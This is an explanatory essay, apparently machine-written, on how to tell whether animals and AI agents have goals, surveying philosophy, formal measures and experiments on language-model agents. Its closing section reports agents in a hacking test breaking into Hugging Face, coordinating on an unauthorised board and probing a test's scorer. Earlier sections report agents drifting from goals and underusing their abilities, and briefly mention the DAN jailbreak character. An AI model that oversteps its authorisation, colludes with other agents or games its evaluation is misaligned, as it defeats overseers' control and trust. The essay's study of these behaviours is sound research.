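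In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) developed this answer using the idea of compression. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. Suppose a strip of 1,000 squares alternates between black and white, with three mistakes. "Alternating, except at squares 112, 480 and 733" is much shorter than a list of 1,000 colours and loses no information, whereas a random strip usually has no such shortcut. Beliefs and desires would be real because they compress so much behaviour, and a few irrational actions don't destroy the pattern, just as three wrong squares don't destroy the alternation.

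Dennett accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit a person about equally well, and that there might be no fact about which was correct. Some critics thought this conceded too much. Dennett (1994) answered several essays in *Get Real*, including one titled "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist the compression account is and proposes a stricter one, which requires that a short program be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. Someone could match the jostling of molecules in a rock with the moves of a chess game, but the translation would have to contain the whole game, so it would be too long for the rock to count as playing chess.

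### Bennett's rule

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives a more practical guide to when an animal's behaviour justifies attributing beliefs and goals to it. He imagines an animal that cries out whenever it sees a dark patch near the middle of a clear sky. It may be warning its group about a predator, or the sight may simply trigger the cry.

To find out, the observer varies the circumstances. Suppose the animal also cries out at a certain smell, a rustle in the grass, and dozens of other things. The observer should first look for a single hidden trigger, such as a faint scent present every time. If there isn't one, and the occasions share only that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, then the simplest description of its behaviour has to mention predators. The observer may then say that the animal thinks a predator is nearby, wants its companions to be safe, and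 cries out because it thinks that will help.

An observer may therefore attribute a goal only if it explains a range of behaviour that no single simpler mechanism explains. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because a metal strip that bends as it warms accounts for everything the thermostat does. The detours of the *Portia* spider don't meet it either if one rule about horizontal lines produces all of them. The rat early in training is a better candidate, because "it presses when it sees the lever" can't explain why it presses less after devaluation.

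Bennett regarded the preference for the simplest mental explanation as advice that happens to suit this planet, where most minds are fairly simple. He did not think the simplest explanation must be true. If two explanations predict different behaviour, researchers should run the experiment.

An observer needs much more evidence to attribute more sophisticated goals. To show that an animal wants its companions to *believe* something, and not merely to dive under a bush, the observer would need to see the companions use the information in many unrelated ways. Bennett's example is an object that the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts, depending on their needs. He suspected that no nonhuman animal would ever provide such evidence, though he was unsure how pessimistic to be.

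Bennett also left a problem unsolved. Suppose an animal met every condition for having a belief, and scientists then found that its brain contained thousands of separate mechanisms, each handling a single kind of input. This is Block's machine on a smaller scale, and Bennett was sometimes inclined to say that the animal had the belief anyway. His rule permits that answer, since thousands of mechanisms are not simpler than one belief. But the discovery would change what we should expect, because an animal that acts on a belief might cope with a new sign of a predator, whereas one with a separate mechanism for each old sign would probably ignore it.

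### Changing what actions do

Bennett's rule leaves "simpler" and "range" to the observer's judgement. Computer scientists have tried to be more exact. In 2023 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. In simplified form, let T(x | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome x, and let π(T) be the policy the system has when T describes the effects of its actions. The system is an agent if

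π(T) ≠ π(T′)

for some alternative set of effects T′.

A mouse in a corridor with cheese at the right-hand end normally steps right. Someone then installs a moving floor, so that stepping right carries the mouse left and stepping left carries it right. If the mouse comes to step left, its policy depends on what its steps achieve, and it counts as an agent. A stone that happens to hold down some papers is not an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if a different shape held them better.

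Kenton and colleagues also use such changes to identify the agent's goals. If the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to a change in how the floor works, so its position is only a means. The cheese is a goal because the mouse would still respond to a change in how to get it, even if nothing else in the model depended on the cheese.

Hershberger ran a version of this test with his reversed runway, and most of his chicks failed. The test is less demanding than Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, though, because a model-free learner would pass given time to learn from the new results.

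Whether a system passes the test also depends on when the change happens. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake won't correct itself, but an engineer who knew about the air conditioner beforehand would have reversed the switch. The thermostat therefore fails the test on its own but may pass when considered together with the process that produced it.

### A score for goal-directedness

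Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024 that comes closer to Dennett's idea. The observer supposes that the system has a certain utility function U, which gives each result a number for how good it is, and asks how much better this predicts the system's choices than guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, the prediction is

π_β(a | s) = exp[βU(s, a)] / Σ exp[βU(s, a′)]

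where s is the situation and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. If β is 0, the formula makes every action equally likely. As β grows, it puts more and more probability on the best action. The score for U is then

max over β of E{log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)}

where E averages over what the system really does. (For a series of choices, the utility expected from later steps takes the place of U.)

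Suppose a worm appears at random on a salamander's left or right, and the salamander turns toward it 80 per cent of the time. The observer sets U at 1 for turning toward the worm and 0 for turning away. The best fit is β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which predicts the observed 80 per cent. The score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits. A salamander that always turned toward the worm would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that turned at random would score 0.

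The measure makes "predicts well" a matter of degree, but it doesn't show why the prediction works. A thermostat whose switch always closes below 20 degrees gets the full score for keeping the room at 20 degrees. An overtrained rat also scores well for wanting food, and the prediction fails only once the food loses its value. How informative the score is therefore depends on the situations in which it is measured. The observer also has to limit which utility functions are allowed, because one can always invent a function that rewards exactly what the system did.

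### Intended results and side effects

Even an observer who knows that an agent has goals may not know which results of an action it was aiming at. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues suggested a test in 2024. An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been going to happen anyway. In simplified form, suppose the agent does a, which brings about outcome x. It intended x if there is some alternative action a′ for which

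U(a) ≤ U(a′, with x happening anyway)

In other words, once x no longer depends on the agent, doing something else would be at least as good.

In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, lights the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Suppose he values the light at 10 and the walk to the switch at −1, and does not care whether a prowler is alerted. Flipping the switch then gives him 10 − 1 = 9, and staying in his chair gives him 0. If the light had been about to come on anyway, staying put would have given him 10, so he would not have flipped the switch. He therefore intended to light the room. If something else had been about to alert the prowler, staying put would still have given him 0 and he would still have flipped the switch, so alerting the prowler was a side effect.

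The test also counts the means to a goal as intended. If current had been about to reach the bulb anyway, he would have stayed in his chair, so he intended the current to flow as well as the light to come on.

Now suppose he knows about the prowler and would like to scare him off. If scaring him is worth only 0.5, flipping the switch is worth 9.5. Staying put would be worth 10 if the light were guaranteed to come on anyway, so the light alone still explains why he flipped the switch, and scaring the prowler is a welcome side effect. If scaring the prowler is worth 3, flipping the switch is worth 12. Staying put would be worth 10 with only the light guaranteed, 3 with only the scare guaranteed, and 13 with both, so he would stay put only if both were guaranteed. For this reason, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would have made another action at least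 as good. Here that set contains both outcomes, so he intended to light the room *and* to scare the prowler.

Contingency degradation, in which a rat gets food whether or not it presses a lever, is already much the same test as Ward's. So an animal can take Ward's test, at least in simple cases.

Comparing utilities gives the right answer only if the agent's behaviour follows from its utilities. In the case of the nervous climber, the comparison wrongly implies that he let go in order to be rid of the weight. An observer who doesn't know whether the behaviour follows from the utilities has to arrange for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does, and see whether the behaviour changes.

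### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

The measures so far rely on outside observation. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies behaviour by the kind of calculation that could produce it. It uses active inference, a theory in which an agent has a model of what causes its sensations and acts to keep those sensations close to the ones it expects. The agent's preferences are expectations, so an agent that prefers warmth expects to feel warm.

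One classification distinguishes reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. Behaviour is reactive if the system responds without predicting what its action will lead to, as a thermostat does, or a program that looks up the stored value of each action. Behaviour is sentient, in this sense, if the system chooses by predicting what it will sense after each action. It is intentional if the system also works toward a particular end state, possibly many steps away.

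A sentient system chooses course of action u with probability

P(u) = σ(−G)

Here σ converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so that an action with a lower G is more likely. G is the expected free energy:

G(u) = D_KL[Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c)] − E[ln Q(o | s, u)]

In the first term, Q(o | u) is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it does u, and P(o | c) describes what it prefers to observe. D_KL measures how far the prediction differs from the preference. The last term is larger when a hidden state s of the world could produce many different observations, so the agent tends to avoid situations where its observations would be an unreliable guide to the hidden state.

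Suppose an agent in a maze prefers dry floors to wet ones, with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. If it goes left, it expects a dry floor with probability 0.9, which matches its preferences, so D_KL is 0. If it goes right, it expects a dry floor with probability 0.5, and D_KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If each place always looks the same, the last term is 0. The agent then goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵¹), or about 62 per cent.

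An intentional system uses a different rule:

P(u) = σ(−G − H)

H is a penalty for actions that make no progress toward the goal. The agent finds H by working backwards from the goal, noting which places lead there in one step, then in two, and so on. If the exit lies to the right and the left-hand passage is a dead end, going left might carry a penalty of 4. This lowers the probability of going left from about 62 per cent to 3 per cent, and the agent accepts the risk of a wet floor to reach the exit.

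These names don't match the distinctions that psychologists draw. A rat that stops pressing a lever because the food now disgusts it is choosing by predicted consequences. That is enough for "sentient" behaviour in this scheme, but it also meets the usual test for goal-directed action. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might reach the sentient level and mammals the intentional one, but the ball-rolling bumblebees make it risky to place all insects below the intentional level.

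### Neurons that played Pong

The classification grew out of an experiment published in 2022, in which neurons in a dish learned to play Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Electrodes sent the cells signals about the game, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. After a miss, the researchers sent the cells unpredictable noise or restarted the game unpredictably. They reasoned that although nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding, the cells should change their activity to avoid surprises if active inference is right.

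Friston and colleagues, including Brett Kagan from the team that ran the experiment, simulated the cultures with a program that predicted the consequences of its actions but had no goal state. It learned to play, then failed when they made the game harder. Adding the penalty H restored its performance. They concluded that real cultures "may exhibit sentient behaviour, but not intentional behaviour".

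This is reasonable as far as the simulation goes, because if a program without a goal state can reproduce the cells' play, their play doesn't require one. But the harder game was used to test programs, and testing the cells on it would be more informative. Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour. That is doubtful because they compare their theory mainly with model-free learning, and other reinforcement learners do predict the results of their actions. The burst of noise could also be described as a punishment rather than a surprise, and it isn't clear that the experiment could distinguish the two.

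The paper's vocabulary was more controversial than its result. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that some critics rejected the word "sentient", which most people use to mean able to feel. The cells' control of the paddle is not evidence about whether they felt anything. The paper defines its terms carefully and leaves the question of experience open, so the claim is not wrong under those definitions. But "predictive" would have described the same behaviour without suggesting that the cells had feelings.

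In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, extend this approach to AI. They identify an agent's beliefs with its estimates of the hidden state of the world, and its desires with the observations it prefers. An observer who can read both from the model can explain each action in the way Davidson recommended. They grade agency by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. An agent with three actions that lead to three different observations has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions make no difference to what it observes has none.

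Empowerment measures what a system could bring about, not what it is trying to bring about. A device that lit one of three lamps at random would also have 1.58 bits of empowerment if it could detect which lamp was on. The beliefs and desires in these models are easy to read because the researchers put them there, whereas inner states that a system developed during training would be unlabeled.

### Does the choice of frame make goals arbitrary?

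Every measure above requires someone to decide what to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It divides the 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and claims that applying each one requires the observer to make a further choice. The paper calls the set of four choices a reference frame.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
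|---|---|---|
| The agent is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in the causal model | A model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another |
| It has goals | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can count as aiming at 20 |
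| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

For the second condition, they can quote Kenton and colleagues, who wrote that finding an agent is "relative to a frame". For the third, they point out that a utility function that gives every result the value 0 is consistent with any behaviour. They call the choice of frame arbitrary but admit that they have no formal proof and haven't yet defined a frame mathematically.

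The argument establishes that an observer has to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that all answers are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have an exact rule for converting one figure into the other, and nobody has such a rule for agency. Dennett similarly wrote that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it works are objective. Once the observer has fixed the salamander's options and what counts as success, anyone can check the figure of 0.28 bits.

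Some frames are also worse than others. A utility function that is 0 everywhere is consistent with all behaviour but predicts none of it, so it scores 0 on MacDermott's measure. The lectern can get a high score only if the observer pretends it could have walked away. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a good way to choose between frames.

Evidence further limits which goals an observer may attribute. Dennett borrowed a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a very short message in cipher might have two sensible solutions but a long one almost never does. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that machines open to more than one intentional interpretation are rare, and occur only when the problem has some symmetry. Experiments such as devaluation help even more than long observation, because they can distinguish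 between two interpretations that previously fitted the evidence equally well.

Whether an observer may attribute goals to an AI agent can depend on which question the observer asks. A coding agent that reads an error message and edits a different line has adapted if the observer counts changes in what it does, but not if the observer counts only changes in the network's weights. Similarly, if the effects of its commands had been changed before training, the agent would probably have learned a different policy, but changing them after training might make no difference. The change before training is the relevant one for studying how training shapes behaviour. Someone who wants to know what the agent will do on their own computer should ask about the change after training, and should count the agent's tools and any memory it keeps between tasks as part of the agent.

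## What the tests show about AI agents

Most experiments on language-model agents begin with a researcher telling the agent its goal, which is impossible with a rat. These experiments therefore show more about how an agent pursues a goal, and when it gives up, than about whether it wants the result. The models also differ greatly in size and age, and newer ones may lack weaknesses that researchers found in early 2025.

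### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model OpenAI released in 2025. They drew mazes as grids of text symbols, showed the model the whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. About 97 per cent of its moves were the best available on 7 by 7 grids, falling to about 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. It did about as well when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't relying on one familiar layout.

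In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It did so and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

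Removing the door is a little like contingency degradation, because fetching the key no longer makes any difference. An agent that fetched the key only to open the door should now ignore it, and this one mostly did. Its lapses resemble those of Hershberger's chicks, which turned toward food when they should have walked away. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model read in its prompt what keys and doors do, whereas a rat has to discover what its lever does.

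Stronger models have achieved a harder kind of goal. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six frontier models and a group of people 600 tasks in which the agent had to make another character believe something by moving objects and directing people, without telling the character directly. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the people, though it became less reliable when the context changed. Bennett doubted that any nonhuman animal would ever give good evidence of wanting its companions to believe something. GPT-5 can evidently work toward such a result when asked, but these tasks don't test whether it wants anything apart from what the instruction specifies.

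### Looking inside for the goal

On Okasha's account, behaviour is goal-directed if an inner state that represents the goal helps cause the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues looked for such a state in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each grid square from the activations. The probe was right for roughly 70 per cent of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls.

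On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. We would expect this of an agent that has a goal and a faulty belief about where things are. But a randomly wrong map would also make many errors look right, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves from the model's activations. Using activations recorded after the model had finished its written reasoning, it got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore hold some information about a plan, but mostly about its first step.

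It is harder to show that the map causes the agent's choices. When the researchers altered the activations as if the agent or the goal had moved, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. Altering one layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect, so the probe may have found information that the model wasn't using there. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes calling an inner state a belief, a desire or an intention only if it plays the characteristic role of exactly one of them. By that standard, the decoded map is a candidate for a belief, but nobody has yet shown that it plays that role.

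An experiment on poetry comes closer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations contained patterns that stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green".

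This fits Okasha's account much better. The pattern represented a word still several words away, and changing it changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the goal was only one line ahead, so the result can't show whether a similar state guides an agent through an hour of debugging.

A later study by Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), bears on Anscombe's idea that agents know what they are doing without having to observe it. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the activation pattern for that word at a point before the reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, large models from 2025, showed the effect most clearly.

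The model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state, since the text was the same both times. That is a little like the knowledge Anscombe described. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, so the planted pattern made it claim an intention it never had. Stimulating the parietal cortex similarly made patients believe they had moved. Lindsey described such abilities as highly unreliable. An agent's account of what it meant to do is therefore some evidence about its inner state, but weak evidence about why it acted.

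### Doing less than they can

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these causes apart. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now well behind the strongest models. In one task, the model had three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Measurements of a block were typically off by about a tenth, but the model could measure any number of times.

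The researchers first found out how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when that was its whole task. From this they calculated how tall a tower it could build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. They scored it with

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the average height the model reached, R₀ is the average height from choosing blocks at random, and R* is the height calculated for full use of the model's ability. If R₀ is 15 centimetres, R* is 18 and R is 16.5, the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses its ability fully.

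Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. On a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

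By Bratman's standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to take the means it had identified. It may still have had a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may also train models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and an animal likewise trades food against the effort of getting it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score probably measures something fairly general about them. The researchers couldn't systematically test models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's responses.

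### Losing the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails from the fund's staff and investors then pushed it toward the other aim, without ordering it to change. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the stated goal was to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully greatly reduced the drift.

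The agents had more trouble in another version of the test, where they pursued profit for a while as a step toward cutting emissions and then had to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64. The agents more often failed to sell the old shares than bought the wrong new ones.

The researchers first tested whether agents drifted because their instructions were now far back in the text. Filler of the same length produced much less drift, so distance alone does not explain it. They then replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense. The more nonsense there was, the worse the agents did at returning to their goal. This suggests that they were partly continuing the pattern of whatever they appeared to have done before, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion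 were not statistically significant. The result looks like a habit, except that the agents picked up these responses from their own record, without any reward having strengthened them.

Newer models did better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then made each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several of the newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings in the trading simulation. Some of the others identified the correct goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old shares they should have sold.

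One of their tests comes quite close to devaluation. They let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. A fixed routine would not have changed with the goal. But the experimenters told the models what to pursue, and the simulation gave them information throughout. The agents could have passed by following the latest instructions, without having learned what any outcome was worth.

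Agents fail in another way on much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models process). Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop, from which it rarely recovers. These failures are not clearly linked to the model running out of room for text. By Barandiaran and Rama's standard, such a loop is not a sensible way for a goal-directed action to end.

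*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether training by reward makes agents worse at abandoning methods that fail. It used small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by an ideal statistical reasoner. Reward training made the models more decisive without making them persist with failing methods, but only if they already sometimes tried the right alternative, since training can't reward an action that never occurs. This may be why some agents keep repeating a failed command, but the experiment used tiny models and simple puzzles.

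### A devaluation test for a machine

None of these experiments makes an outcome worthless after the agent has learned to work for it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how to do this in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They examine when a machine can help test theories of mental illness, using compulsive behaviour as their example.

The experimenter trains two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one copy briefly and the other at length. The agent must learn from the consequences of its responses, not from a description of them. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value. Like the test used with rats, the final test gives no feedback.

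For example, suppose answering X to a red cue earns a silver token and answering Y to a blue cue earns a gold one. During training, both tokens bring reward. Then, with no cues present, the agent collects silver tokens that no longer bring reward. Finally, the cues return, but no answer earns anything. An agent that answered X in order to get silver should now answer X less often, while still answering Y to blue. If it gives both answers less often, the extra training may simply have disrupted its behaviour.

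The tokens have to appear in the agent's input. A rat tastes its food, but machine training usually uses the reward only to adjust the network's weights. A network that never encounters the outcome may have nothing to expect, and we couldn't then say it was working for that outcome. Each phase should also start with an empty context, so that the agent can't look up what it did before.

Schulz and Scheuber add a control that no animal experiment needs, called a "told copy". This is the original model, without the training, given a written description of the training history. If it responds like the trained copy, reading the description is enough to produce the result. If it doesn't, the training contributed something that the description did not. The experimenter must first check on another task that the model can use such a description, because a small model might ignore it.

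Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the mechanism, as it does in animals. An agent could pass by using a stored map of outcomes instead of planning. Failure would also be ambiguous. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* argues that an agent can keep responding after devaluation even if it uses a model of its choices. Schulz and Scheuber therefore recommend asking the agent which response earned which outcome, then silencing the pathway that links cues directly to responses. If silencing makes the agent sensitive to the outcome's value again, a habit was probably overriding its knowledge.

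This is possible only when researchers can tell the pathways apart. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent with two such pathways, one that behaves like a planner and one that behaves habitually. Disabling the first made the agent's choices less like a planner's. The agent was not a language model, and nobody has identified a similar division in one.

Nobody appears to have published a devaluation test of a language-model agent, and Schulz and Scheuber report none of their own. They examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none included a told copy.

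The nearest experiment, reported in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, is about control over rewards. Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a game in which each copy gave two answers, each A or B. One copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B then A, and 0.1 after anything else. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. In contingency-degradation terms, ΔP was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the first copy and 0 for the second.

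The copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their twins gave it in 634. When both then learned a new task, the copies with control improved faster in all eight pairs. Their extra practice at the rewarded answer might have explained this, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same answers, written in advance. The copy whose rewards followed its answers still learned faster afterwards, so the link between action and reward had a lasting effect on the network. But a model-free learner also responds to that link, and Schulz didn't test how the copies behaved after an outcome lost its value. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the copies acted for the sake of the reward.

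Earlier work used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may bring a reward. Suppose the first choice leads to the less likely place and a reward follows. A model-free learner tends to repeat that first choice, whereas a planner tends to switch to the one that usually leads to the rewarding place. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 behaved like a planner over 20 rounds, and *CogBench* (2024) turned the task into a measure for comparing language models. But the task never stops offering rewards, and it dates from 2011, so GPT-3's training data may have included descriptions of it.

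*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes another reward test, in which a model explores a maze containing "Gold" and "Mold". After each choice, experimenters would push the model's activations toward a pattern associated with doing well or doing badly, and later they would swap the two patterns. This could show whether the model learns what to seek from such states. But the pushes would continue after the swap, so the model could learn the new values by trial and error.

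### Continuing a text or playing a part

A told copy matters so much because a language model has read a great deal about agents. Novels, game guides and psychology textbooks describe how someone with a goal behaves, so a model could produce the same behaviour by continuing the text in a likely way. Schulz and Scheuber illustrated this with a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about a traumatic event and less anxious after a relaxation exercise. They asked models from three other companies to predict how a person would score, and all three got the direction and size of the changes right. The scores therefore can't distinguish an anxious model from one that continues a text about an anxious person.

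In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly suggest that a chatbot plays a character, and that we can talk about what the character wants without supposing that the model wants it. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot also says that it has thought of an object, but if the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that still fits all its earlier replies. The chatbot had not chosen a particular object, and said it had because players of this game say so.

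Such explanations fit much of the evidence. They easily account for anything a model says about its own goals, and they also fit the agent that went after a useless key and the drifting traders, whose earlier replies made similar replies likely. Training by reward can also strengthen a character. Schulz and Scheuber mention a model that was rewarded for giving bad advice and then mentioned DAN more often in its written reasoning. DAN is a rule-breaking character that users invented to get chatbots to drop their restrictions.

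They explain the successes less well. No book contains the route through a maze that a researcher has just generated. To continue the record of a successful run, the network has to find a route, and calling this "continuing text" doesn't explain how it does so. The couplet is even harder to explain this way. The prompt was the same each time, and the line ended differently only because the researchers changed the activations, so the prompt can't explain the difference.

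This evidence doesn't rule out role-play, because a model playing a character could also plan a rhyme. Whether the agent is playing a role matters less to someone whose files it can delete either way. But it does affect what we should predict, because an aim that belongs to a role may disappear when the prompt changes the role. To test for role-play, researchers could ask an untrained copy to play the character, or remove the activation pattern linked to the character and see whether the behaviour continues.

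In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They criticize both fields for relying too much on striking anecdotes, using too few controls and being too quick to see human motives. In the best-known ape case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded from films of his chimpanzee Nim that many of its signs copied ones its teachers had just made. This is fairly similar to AI agents continuing a pattern from their own earlier replies, which researchers discovered by running a control that replaced those replies with nonsense.

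Excessive caution can mislead researchers too. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are*, scientists long denied that animals had complex minds because they feared treating them like people, until evidence accumulated from apes, then crows and parrots, and later octopuses and honeybees. That history is a reason to run experiments that could reveal a goal in an AI agent as well as ones that could show its behavior has another explanation, though it doesn't make anecdotes about chatbots more trustworthy.

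### What ChatGPT wants

*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) starts instead from interpretationism, the view, close to Dennett's, that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. On this view, the fact that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't settle what it wants. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to help its user can predict that it will answer the question, fix the code or ask for a missing detail. Predicting this is much harder for someone who assumes only that ChatGPT produces likely text, because they must still work out which text is likely.

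If ChatGPT played a helpful character consistently enough in every situation, an interpretationist would have little reason to deny that it wanted to help, so role-play is less of an alternative explanation to a real desire. But the desire has to explain more than the answers from which observers inferred it, and some apparent desires don't.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models do better work for outcomes they appear to prefer. The experimenters ranked each model's preferences by having it choose between two outcomes at a time. They then gave the models tasks, such as writing an essay, and linked good work to outcomes that each model had ranked high or low. No model did reliably better work on any task for the outcomes it had ranked high. Telling the models to make the greatest possible effort clearly improved the results, so they were capable of better work.

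These models chose one outcome over another but, unlike a rat early in training, didn't work harder to get it, so their choices probably didn't express desires of the kind that guide action. The same results better support the idea that ChatGPT wants to do what its user asks, because explicitly requesting effort did change the work. The evidence would be stronger if the model also found ways to help that nobody had requested, and stopped once the user no longer needed help.

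Models may also choose different goals than people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) found such differences even in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This counts against the simplest version of the text explanation, on which a model just does what people typically do. Training could still have taught the models to play a character who chooses differently.

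### Motive in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

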